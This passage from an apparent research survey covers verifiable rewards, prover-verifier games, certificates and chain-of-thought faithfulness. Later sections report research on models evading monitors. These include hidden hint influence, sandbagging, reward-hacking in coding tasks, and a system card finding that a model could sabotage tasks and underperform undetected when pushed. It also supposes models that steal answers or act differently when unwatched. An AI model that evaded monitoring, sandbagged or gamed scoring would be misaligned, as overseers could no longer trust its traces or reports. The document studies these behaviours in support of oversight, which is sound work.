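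At every cutoff, the models did better than they could have by only carrying out the steps they were shown. With a cutoff of three, for example, a model limited to those steps could prove its answers only for pairs that Euclid's algorithm finishes in three steps. The models must have learned some way of reaching the coefficients without writing out all the steps, though the experiment doesn't show what it is.

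The experiment covers one easy task, which Euclid's algorithm already solves perfectly. With these methods, each new kind of question needs its own self-proving model. A general-purpose model that can satisfy many different checkers remains a goal for later work.

### Verifiable rewards without certificates

Developers now routinely train large models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which Amit and colleagues describe as RLVF with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. That description fits when a program checks an object or a proof, such as a Golomb ruler or a Lean file, but many RLVR rewards only compare the final answer with an answer key.

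For example, training with an answer key would reward a model for giving 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, whether it supplied good coefficients, bad ones or none. After training, a user who asks a new question has no certificate for the answer, only evidence that the model scored well on other questions. A model trained to satisfy a checker can supply a certificate with its answer, and the user can run the same checker on it.

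### Prover-verifier games

For many tasks, such as deciding whether a program does what a paragraph of English asks, nobody can write a sound checker. In a *prover-verifier game*, the checker is a model that learns to check during training. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced these games for yes/no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Training rewards the verifier for reaching the right answer and the prover for convincing it of one particular answer, right or wrong. The prover's messages are therefore useful only where the verifier can check them. Anil and colleagues found that the game has better stable outcomes if the verifier commits to a way of judging and the prover then responds to it.

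Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied a version of the game to mathematical solutions. It repeats three kinds of training:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

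In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately. This supports the paper's claim that training a model to write text that weak models can verify makes the text easier for people to evaluate. But the same people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, which had become more convincing, so a reader who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution may not be better off.

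A learned verifier also has no proven soundness error s. Without a value for s, the bound β − s gives no guarantee, even if the verifier accepts 96% of answers. Developers can measure how often it accepts the wrong solutions they have collected, but a new prover may find other wrong solutions that it accepts.

A low average error can hide such failures. Suppose a verifier always accepts a wrong answer to one question in 10,000 and judges everything else correctly. Its average error is 0.01%, but it will mislead anyone who asks that question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) therefore distinguishes between minimising the average error, as most machine learning does, and minimising the worst error on any input, which safety-critical uses require.

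They also prove that, for one problem that has a valid proof system, an equilibrium of the 2021 game is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a system, so training the game to a stable outcome may not be enough. Restricting the players' strategies can restore the connection, but it limits what can be proved in the game. Hammond and Adam-Day still favour learned verifiers, because they expect hand-written ones not to scale to the tasks people want from large models.

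### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained to write checkable solutions gave fewer correct answers than one trained only for correctness, a loss they called the *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the model trained to write checkable solutions scored 60% on Kirchner and colleagues' grade-school mathematics problems, while the model trained only for correctness scored 80%.

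Kim and Lee propose dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it. It writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, which help train the verifier to catch them.

The ordinary translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so Kim and Lee make the translator's reward depend on whether that answer is correct. If the verifier rates the translation as more convincing than other attempts at the same problem, the translator is rewarded when the solver's answer is correct and penalized when it is wrong.

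Kim and Lee used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in 2023, as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as verifier. On 1,024 grade-school math problems, the untrained model got 9.6% right and the trained solver 57.0%. Adding the translator to make the solutions checkable lowered accuracy only slightly, to 56.9%. A single model trained by an ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because, as Kim and Lee note, this model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

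Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with human readers, so the results don't show whether the translations are easier for people to check.

They also report that the translator was "faithful" on 99.8% of test problems, meaning that its final answer matched the solver's. This is a much weaker standard than describing what produced the answer. The solver finds the answer and the translator writes the argument afterwards, so the argument could be valid and still bear no relation to how the solver worked.

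### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Developers who reward only the final answer often hope the reasoning will also improve. Two studies from 2025 reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about whether it does.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct outcomes. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience judged whether every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Each judgement went through three rounds of review, each by a different expert. The table covers the 146 problems that asked for an answer rather than a proof.

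| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

About half the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. General logical errors made up 59.8% of the flaws, and guesses made up 34.1%. A typical guess is to test a pattern on a few cases and then assume it always holds.

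Guo and colleagues blame outcome rewards for encouraging such shortcuts. But they examined the models only after training, so their figures can't show whether the rewards made the reasoning better, worse or neither. They also warn that flawed solutions can end up in the training data of later models. Their evidence for this is unclear, because they write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning samples were flawed, but in their table 57.7% is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

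### Why outcome rewards might improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding correct answers indirectly favours valid reasoning. They analyse a common training method in which the model answers the same question many times. Each answer gets 1 point if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training then makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

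Let p be the share of reasoning traces that are valid, a the chance that a valid trace ends in the correct answer, and b the same chance for a flawed trace. The average score is μ = pa + (1 − p)b. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the average push that training gives to each kind of trace is

- valid traces: (a − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(a − b)/σ
- flawed traces: (b − μ)/σ = −p(a − b)/σ

If a is greater than b, training favours valid traces on average. For example, if p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, then μ is 0.54 and σ is about 0.50. Valid traces therefore get an average push of +0.72, and flawed traces get an average push of −0.48.

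The argument is about averages. A flawed trace that happens to reach the correct answer gets the same push of +0.92 as a valid one, and in this example a third of the correct answers come from such traces. If the answer is so easy to guess that a and b are equal, validity makes no difference to the reward. If a bias in the model makes flawed traces succeed more often than valid ones, training favours the flawed ones, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge can happen. Their theorem also covers only the training questions.

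To test the idea, researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with rewards for correct answers. They used a common measure called Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the correct answer. As K grew, the original model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it.

Pass@K is a weak test of reasoning when K is large. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Flawed arguments can also produce correct answers. On one AIME problem, the original model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the right answer, 480.

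Wen and colleagues therefore defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the trained model scored higher than the original model on this measure for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on a fifth benchmark, which included many physics problems.

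### Comparing the two studies

| | Guo and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two models, after training only | One model before and after training |
| Judge | Human experts, three rounds of review | A model with 8 billion parameters, three verdicts per trace |
| Measure | Share of solutions in which every step is sound | Chance that at least one of K attempts has a correct answer and passes the judge |
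| Result | About half the correct answers had sound reasoning | Training raised the measure on both AIME contests |

The judge is the weaker part of Wen and colleagues' study. They checked its verdicts by hand on difficult problems and found that it sometimes contradicted itself, so they reported results for traces that passed at least one, most or all of its three checks. Requiring a trace to pass all three removes many random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

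Guo and colleagues measured how well other models detect flawed solutions. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the flawed solutions and rarely rejects sound ones. Qwen3-32B scored 63% when asked only for a verdict and 77% when also asked to look for specific types of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% when asked only for a verdict. Wen and colleagues asked their judge to classify errors, which probably helped, but Guo and colleagues did not test that judge.

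The two results are compatible, because training can improve a model's reasoning and still leave much of it flawed. Wen and colleagues saw this when they repeated the training. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps onwards. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The model can learn little more from those questions, because nearly every attempt gets the same score. To improve validity further, developers would have to reward the argument itself, for instance by asking for a formal proof and rewarding it only if the kernel accepts it.

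## Why an accepted certificate does not show that an explanation is faithful

A model that supplies a certificate often also explains how it found the answer. When the checker accepts, a user may feel that the explanation has passed too, since both came from the same model. But the checker tested only the answer. The argument that its verdict can't vouch for the explanation has three premises:

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the question x, the answer y and the certificate w, plus any random choices the checker makes.
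2. Different internal processes can produce the same y and w for the same x.
3. An explanation can be true of one of these processes and false of another.

The first two premises imply that the checker treats all such processes alike. The third implies that whether the explanation is faithful depends on which of them produced the answer. An accepted certificate therefore can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

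The first premise also lets users accept certificates from untrusted sources. For the same reason, an accepted certificate reveals very little about where it came from.

An accepted certificate rules out any process that couldn't have produced it. Nobody could find a factor of RSA-260 by dividing by one prime after another, so Eric Lu must have had a better method, outside help or extraordinary luck. But several possibilities usually remain, as they did in Lu's case until he explained his method.

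### Three ways to factor 8,051

A model could reach the answer 83 and the certificate 97 in at least three ways. It could divide 8,051 by one prime after another until 83 leaves no remainder, write 8,051 as the difference of squares 90² − 7², or recall 83 × 97 from its training data. In each case, the checker multiplies 83 by 97 and accepts.

The processes differ on other numbers, as the table shows. The search for squares starts with the smallest whole number whose square exceeds the target and goes up by one each time.

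| Process | 8,051 = 83 × 97 | 8,633 = 89 × 97 | 8,061 = 3 × 2,687 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division by primes | 23 divisions | 24 divisions | 2 divisions |
| Difference of squares | 1 attempt | 1 attempt | 1,256 attempts |
| Recall of 83 × 97 | Immediate | No answer | No answer |

These differences matter to someone who plans to give the model a thousand more numbers, though not to someone who wants only a factor of 8,051. The accepted certificate for 8,051 doesn't help predict how the model will do on the other numbers.

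Making the explanation part of the certificate doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because a model that recalled the factors could still write out the six-line formal proof. To show faithfulness, a checker would need trustworthy evidence about the model's computation, which some researchers are trying to provide.

### Convincing without revealing anything

An ordinary certificate can hint at a method. The factors 83 and 97 are both close to 90, so a difference of squares would have worked well for finding them. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes even these hints, because the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

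Three-colouring is the standard example. The task is to give each point in a network one of three colours so that joined points always differ. Take a pentagon with corners A to E, and suppose the prover has coloured them red, green, red, green and blue. It can prove that a colouring exists without showing it:

1. The prover shuffles the colour names at random. For example, red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green, so the corners are now blue, red, blue, red and green.
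2. It encrypts each corner's colour separately and sends the five sealed messages. It can't change them afterwards.
3. The verifier picks one of the five lines at random, say C–D.
4. The prover unseals the colours of C and D, which are blue and red.
5. The verifier checks that these are two different colours from the permitted three.

They then repeat all five steps with a new shuffle and new encryption.

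We can see why this is convincing by testing a false claim. Adding a sixth point joined to every corner of the pentagon gives a network with ten lines and no valid colouring, because the new point uses up one colour and the pentagon can't be coloured with the other two. Whatever colours a dishonest prover seals, at least one of the ten lines will fail the test. Each round exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/10, so the chance of it surviving 132 rounds is below one in a million.

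The shuffle keeps the verifier from learning anything about the original pentagon's colouring. The verifier can see six ordered pairs of different colours, and all six are equally likely whichever valid colouring the prover has. The verifier could produce the same kind of result alone by rolling a die. Comparing rounds doesn't help. If A is blue in one round and C is blue in another, they may or may not share a colour in the original colouring, since the names changed between rounds. A and C match in this prover's colouring, but they differ in another valid one: red, green, blue, green, blue.

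Two provers whose certificates are different colourings look the same to the verifier. Passing every round is strong evidence that a prover has a colouring, but it does not show whether the prover searched for the colouring, remembered it or stole it.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that this method extends to any formal mathematical proof, because such a proof can be translated into a solution to an NP-complete problem such as three-colouring. Someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, could convince experts that they had a proof while revealing only an upper limit on its length. The secrecy depends on the encryption, because a verifier who could break all the seals in one round could read the whole solution.

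### Valid explanations and faithful ones

Checking an explanation line by line tests whether it is valid, meaning whether its steps follow from one another, but not whether it is faithful. A valid explanation can be faithful or unfaithful, and so can an invalid one. In each row of the table, the model answers 83 with the certificate 97.

| Explanation | What the model did | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
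| 8,051 is 90² − 7², so the factors are 83 and 97 | Found the two squares | Yes | Yes |
| 8,051 is 90² − 7², so the factors are 83 and 97 | Recalled 83 × 97 | Yes | No |
| 8,051 ends in 1, so its factors must end in 3 and 7, and trying such pairs gives 83 × 97 | Tried those pairs | No | Yes |
| 8,051 is 90² − 8², so the factors are 83 and 97 | Recalled 83 × 97 | No | No |

The first two explanations are identical, so no reader could tell from the text which one is faithful. The third is invalid because two factors ending in 1, or two ending in 9, also give a product ending in 1. But knowing that the model reasons this way is useful, because we can then predict that it will fail on 7,171, which is 71 × 101.

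Guo and colleagues found that about half of the correct answers they examined came with flawed reasoning. This finding is therefore about validity. A model may have followed the flawed argument it wrote, or it may have reached the answer in some other way.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness by comparing two kinds of dependence. For each step in a trace, they identify the earlier steps that suffice to derive it. They estimate how much the model's choice of that step depended on those earlier steps (D₂) and how much extra influence the rest of the earlier text had (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). In the six-line proof, line 5 follows from line 4. If line 1 still affected how likely the model was to write line 5, that influence would count towards D₁.

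On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, this measure was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate model gives more faithful explanations. The measure covers only dependence on earlier steps in the trace, so it could miss a memorised answer that depended on none of them.

### Planting a hint

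To test faithfulness, researchers need evidence other than the model's own account of what caused an answer. One way to get it is to supply the cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledged the hint in its trace. The argument above doesn't rule out this test, because the test compares two runs, while a checker receives the output of only one.

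Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how the method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in the traces. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes this as evidence against a simple picture in which the question leads to the trace and the trace alone leads to the answer. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answers changed. The effect varied considerably by task.

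In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Young extended this experiment to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from nine families and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 300 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and all 198 questions from GPQA Diamond. It answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models.

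Five of the hints were text, and they changed the answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. The sixth moved the target answer to position A, but it rarely changed the answer, and Young left it out of the main results. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied on the hint rather than just mentioning it. By this standard, 69.7% of the traces were faithful. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

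DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader standard. The experiment also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, but any change to a prompt can alter some answers by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the trace to mention.

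The method may also work less well on newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models, which made the tests less informative. The post argues that the tests still mostly work.

### How the rate depends on the classifier

Somebody has to decide whether a trace acknowledges a hint, and this can be hard. For example, a trace might contain "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out", followed by an argument for B. This trace mentions the hint but presents the answer as independent of it.

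Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The second accepted every trace that matched a pattern and sent the rest to three AI judges, which decided by majority vote, and it classified 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the traces itself and produced the 69.7% figure above. The 74.4% figure is uncertain, because Young's results for individual models agree with it but those for individual hints imply about 82%.

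The next table compares the other two classifiers on each hint.

| What the hint told the model | Patterns, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question gave this as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
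| Someone had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The classifiers disagreed most on the professor hint. In 883 cases, the pattern-based classifier labeled a trace faithful and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Nearly all these traces mentioned the professor, but the classifiers differed on whether a mention was enough for a trace to be counted as faithful.

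The choice of classifier also changed the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pattern-based classifier and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These changes contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable. Young didn't compare the classifiers with human judgements, so the experiment can't show which is most accurate. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined an acknowledgement.

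### Thinking text and answer text

Many reasoning models write a long thinking text before a separate, usually shorter answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer. Some of these cases used the position hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
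| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Answer text only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the thinking text contains keywords that someone who reads only the answer would miss. Models that acknowledge hints in their thinking text don't necessarily do so in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest faithfulness rate under Sonnet, 84.9%, but none of its 819 answers contained a keyword. Qwen3.5-27B had a lower faithfulness rate, 68.3%, but only 19.6% of its cases had keywords in the thinking text but none in the answer.

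*Lie to Me* overstates its evidence when it describes the gap as systematic suppression. A short answer has less room to mention anything, and some of the keywords are ordinary words. For the hint about an earlier conversation, they include "consistent", which a model could easily use while comparing options. Keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 72.2% of the cases with that hint, yet Sonnet judged just 35.5% of the traces faithful. Young's later paper proposes that the gap results from how developers train models, not from intentional deception.

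### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Researchers disagree about what the hint experiments show. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a trace as an account of how a model works. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret models, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test does not distinguish an unfaithful trace from an incomplete one. A model performs too many calculations at once for a short text to report them all, so a trace may leave out the hint and still describe part of what led to the answer.

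To test this, they asked whether traces that didn't mention a hint still carried its influence. Let x be the original question and c its trace, and let x′ be the question with the hint and c′ the trace written in response. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, there are two effects to compare:

- direct effect: the average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect: the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

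The direct effect is the change in p from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is the change in p from using the trace written with the hint while leaving the hint out of the question. Suppose p is 10% for the original question and trace. If adding the hint alone raises p to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If swapping in the new trace alone raises it to 30%, the indirect effect is 20 points.

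When the hint came from a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models and all three sets of questions they tested. This means the traces helped produce the answers and weren't just added afterwards. But that doesn't make them good explanations. A professor's hint might lead a model to write a one-sided case for B, which might then make B more likely. Someone reading that case would still not learn that the hint had prompted it.

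In another test, the researchers sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, that chance was almost 90%. Sampling more traces made little difference for the small models when the hint came from tags or marked answers. The result suggests that some omissions are due to chance or selection, but a user normally reads only one trace.

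Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the AI judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was often wrong, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They also ran two tests of whether removing a trace or its steps changes the answer. Their conclusions stayed the same when they repeated these tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

### Tasks that need written steps

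A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything down, but other tasks are too hard for it to solve without intermediate steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a trace may be useful for monitoring even if it isn't always faithful. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan.

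METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Some clues were so complex that a model needed written steps to use them. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the traces in those cases almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to recognise that the model was using a clue. This supports monitoring traces for complex actions that require written planning, but it doesn't extend to simple influences, such as most planted hints.

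*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) reported exceptions. The models in its experiments needed their traces to reach the answer, so they can't simply have worked it out in advance and written a justification afterwards. Monitors still missed what they were looking for. A trace can be necessary for one part of a task but omit another. For example, a model assessing a loan might need to write out pages of arithmetic but never mention that the applicant's name affected its decision.

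In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default look for a model's reasoning in its internal states. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit of a long trace when meaningless filler replaces its words, so the extra computation must matter more than the text. In other experiments, researchers could predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct before the trace had spelled out the reasoning. But Wang accepts that the reasoning can take place in the text when a task forces the model to work through explicit steps, for example by running a program it has written. Wang presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis because this position paper relies on existing studies, many of which changed the text and the amount of computation together.

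An incomplete trace can still be enough for some purposes, such as detecting cheating, where a monitor needs only some sign of it and not a full account of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors reliably caught models exploiting flaws in the scoring of coding tasks. It also cites mixed results for detecting *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately performs below its ability, so success with one kind of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee success with another.

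### When the process matters

For many tasks, such as factoring 8,051 or finding a valid timetable, the certificate is enough and a user can ignore the whole dispute. Other questions are about the process itself:

- *Behaviour on new inputs.* A model that recalled 83 × 97 will fail on 8,633, but the certificate for 8,051 looks the same as one from a general method.
- *Unsafe methods.* A model asked to factor an RSA key could break into the owner's computer and copy the factors. The multiplication would be correct, and a checker for factors would accept it.
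- *Motives.* A model may write good code because the task calls for it, or because it has noticed that someone is testing it. The same code passes the same proof, but the model might behave differently when it believes nobody is watching.

AI laboratories therefore still monitor traces, despite evidence that they can be unfaithful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says the company monitors the full record of the model's work, including its traces, during internal use. It also monitors external use for signs of misalignment whenever Astra has access to tools.

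The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, a safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines *monitorability* as how much incriminating information a trace contains about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its traces and was less likely to include such information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

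OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade the monitors. It found no sign that the model was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the system card reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that it was significantly lower than Sol's for most output lengths.

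OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. If the flagging system relied partly on traces, some of the improvement could be because Astra's traces reveal less. OpenAI says it still wants to keep traces useful for monitoring, but that the results show the need for ways to audit a model without them.

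## Certificates about the reasoning or the model's computation

A checker given only the question, the answer and an ordinary certificate can't determine how the model reached the answer. Some researchers have tried to also certify the steps in the model's reasoning, the connection between training data and a prediction, or the computation that produced the output.

### Claims that follow from given facts

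Sheshanarayana and Magar (2025), in *ProofSketch*, check short claims that a model writes in support of its answer. They use ProofWriter, a collection of logic problems in ordinary language. Each problem gives facts and rules, then a statement that the model must label true, false or unknown. For example:

- Fact: Anne is kind.
- Rule: If someone is kind, they are green.
- Statement: Anne is round.

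A program first applies the rules to the facts until no new facts appear. The result, called the closure, contains "Anne is kind" and "Anne is green" in this example. If the closure settles the statement, the program returns the answer itself. Otherwise the model writes up to four short sketches, each with an answer and a few claims such as "Anne is green". The program certifies a sketch if all its claims are in the closure.

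The right answer is "unknown". Suppose the model answers "true" and gives the claims "Anne is kind" and "Anne is green". Both claims are in the closure, so the program certifies the sketch, even though neither shows that Anne is round. The program tests whether each claim follows from the problem, but not whether the claims imply the answer.

In a test on 300 problems, the program certified 84% of Mistral-7B's responses, but only 52% of the answers were correct. That is 252 certified responses and 156 correct answers, so at least 96 of the certified responses (38%) had wrong answers. The other two models had fewer certified responses than correct answers, so their totals don't show how many certified responses had wrong answers.

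A certified response guarantees only that the listed claims follow from the facts and rules as the program read them. A stricter checker could also require the claims to imply the answer. That would work for "true" and "false", but a list of true claims can't show that the answer is "unknown". The checker could verify "unknown" only if the closure were guaranteed to contain every consequence of the facts and rules, and the program could then look up every answer without the model.

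With this method, Mistral-7B used an average of 28 tokens per question, compared with 102 when it wrote up to ten reasoning steps. Its accuracy was also higher, at 52% compared with 41%.

The certificate does not show whether the claims are faithful to the model's reasoning. The program prioritizes sketches whose claims pass, whether or not those claims influenced the model's answer. It can also keep the model's claims but replace its answer with one from the closure, so the claims accompany an answer the model did not give.

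### Steps that lead to the conclusion

Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026), in *ProofSketcher*, close the gap between the claims and the answer. Their model writes an outline of a proof in a small formal language, and a trusted kernel works out what each step requires. Suppose the theorem is that one of n and n + 1 is even for every whole number n, and the model's only step is to split on whether n is even. The kernel turns this step into two obligations:

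1. If n is even, then one of n and n + 1 is even.
2. If n is not even, then one of n and n + 1 is even.

The kernel generates both cases by a fixed rule, so the model can't leave one out. It proves each obligation with its own rules or sends it to an outside solver, which must return a certificate. If an obligation fails, the kernel reports the step and the reason, and the model rewrites only that part. The kernel accepts the theorem only after it has a proof of every obligation.

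An accepted outline therefore guarantees that the formal statement is true, as a Lean proof does. The user has to trust the kernel, the certificate checker and the program that translates obligations into the solver's format. Kommuru and colleagues call this translation a common source of subtle errors. They report that the system proved 92% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level theorems, and 45% of those in ProofNet.

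The certificate also shows that the final outline is valid. But like a Lean proof that a model revises until it passes, the outline may not match the argument the model started with, let alone the model's computation.

### Keeping the first part of a trace

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose, which a kernel can't check. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee instead. Its method keeps the beginning of a trace and passes the rest on for review or repair.

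One of their examples is about a boy with 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is how likely a random card is to be a water card. The model's trace starts like this:

| Step | Risk score |
|---|---|
| The initial total is 30 + 20 + 40 = 90 | 0.004 |
| The water cards after losing 8 are 40 − 8 = 32 | 0.000 |
| The new total after buying 14 is 90 + 14 = 104 | 0.473 |

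The third step leaves out the 8 lost cards, and the total should be 96. A separate scoring method assigns the risk scores, and the threshold for this kind of problem is 0.156. The certification method keeps the first two steps and stops at the third, so later steps stay uncertified even if their scores are low. A model that continued from the two kept steps found the correct answer of about 33%.

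The guarantee comes from how Cheung and colleagues set the threshold. They take n traces in which someone has already labelled the errors, and count a failure whenever the kept part of a trace contains a labelled error. For a target error rate α, they choose the highest threshold at which

(1 + number of failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 labelled traces and a target of 5%, the threshold must cause no more than four failures among them. If a new trace also fails at that threshold, it is one of at most five failures among 100 traces. A new trace of the same kind is no more likely than the others to be among those five, so its chance of failing is at most 5%.

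This holds even if the risk scores are poor, though the method then usually keeps less of each trace. On grade-school problems with a 5% target, the method kept 81.6% of the steps, compared with 77.9% for one that accepts or rejects whole traces, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The 5% is an average, so it doesn't prove that any particular trace is free of errors. Suppose 10% of the questions are hard, and the kept parts contain an error for half of the hard questions and none of the rest. The average error rate is 5%, but someone who asks only hard questions gets an error half the time.

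The guarantee also assumes that new traces are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same model, prompts and mix of questions. If developers later train the model to get low risk scores, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. A sound checker's guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, so it still holds if the model is trained to pass the checker.

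The method doesn't test faithfulness, because the labels mark errors in the reasoning, not what caused the answer. A model that recalled the product 83 × 97 from memory could still write out a correct difference-of-squares argument, and the method could rightly keep all of it. The same calculation would work with labels that mark unfaithful steps, but someone would have to know which steps are unfaithful. Researchers can learn this from hint experiments only for causes they planted themselves.

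### Training examples as proof

Many predictions have no formal statement that a checker could test directly. For instance, a program might learn to sort items into positive and negative from labelled examples. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) ask when a few of those examples can prove that a new prediction is correct.

A certificate can be a subset of the training data. Let H be a class of possible classification rules and b the number of mistakes tolerated. The subset certifies the label y for a new item x if every rule in H that makes at most b mistakes on the subset gives x the label y. The certificate proves that y is correct if the true rule belongs to H and at most b training examples are corrupted.

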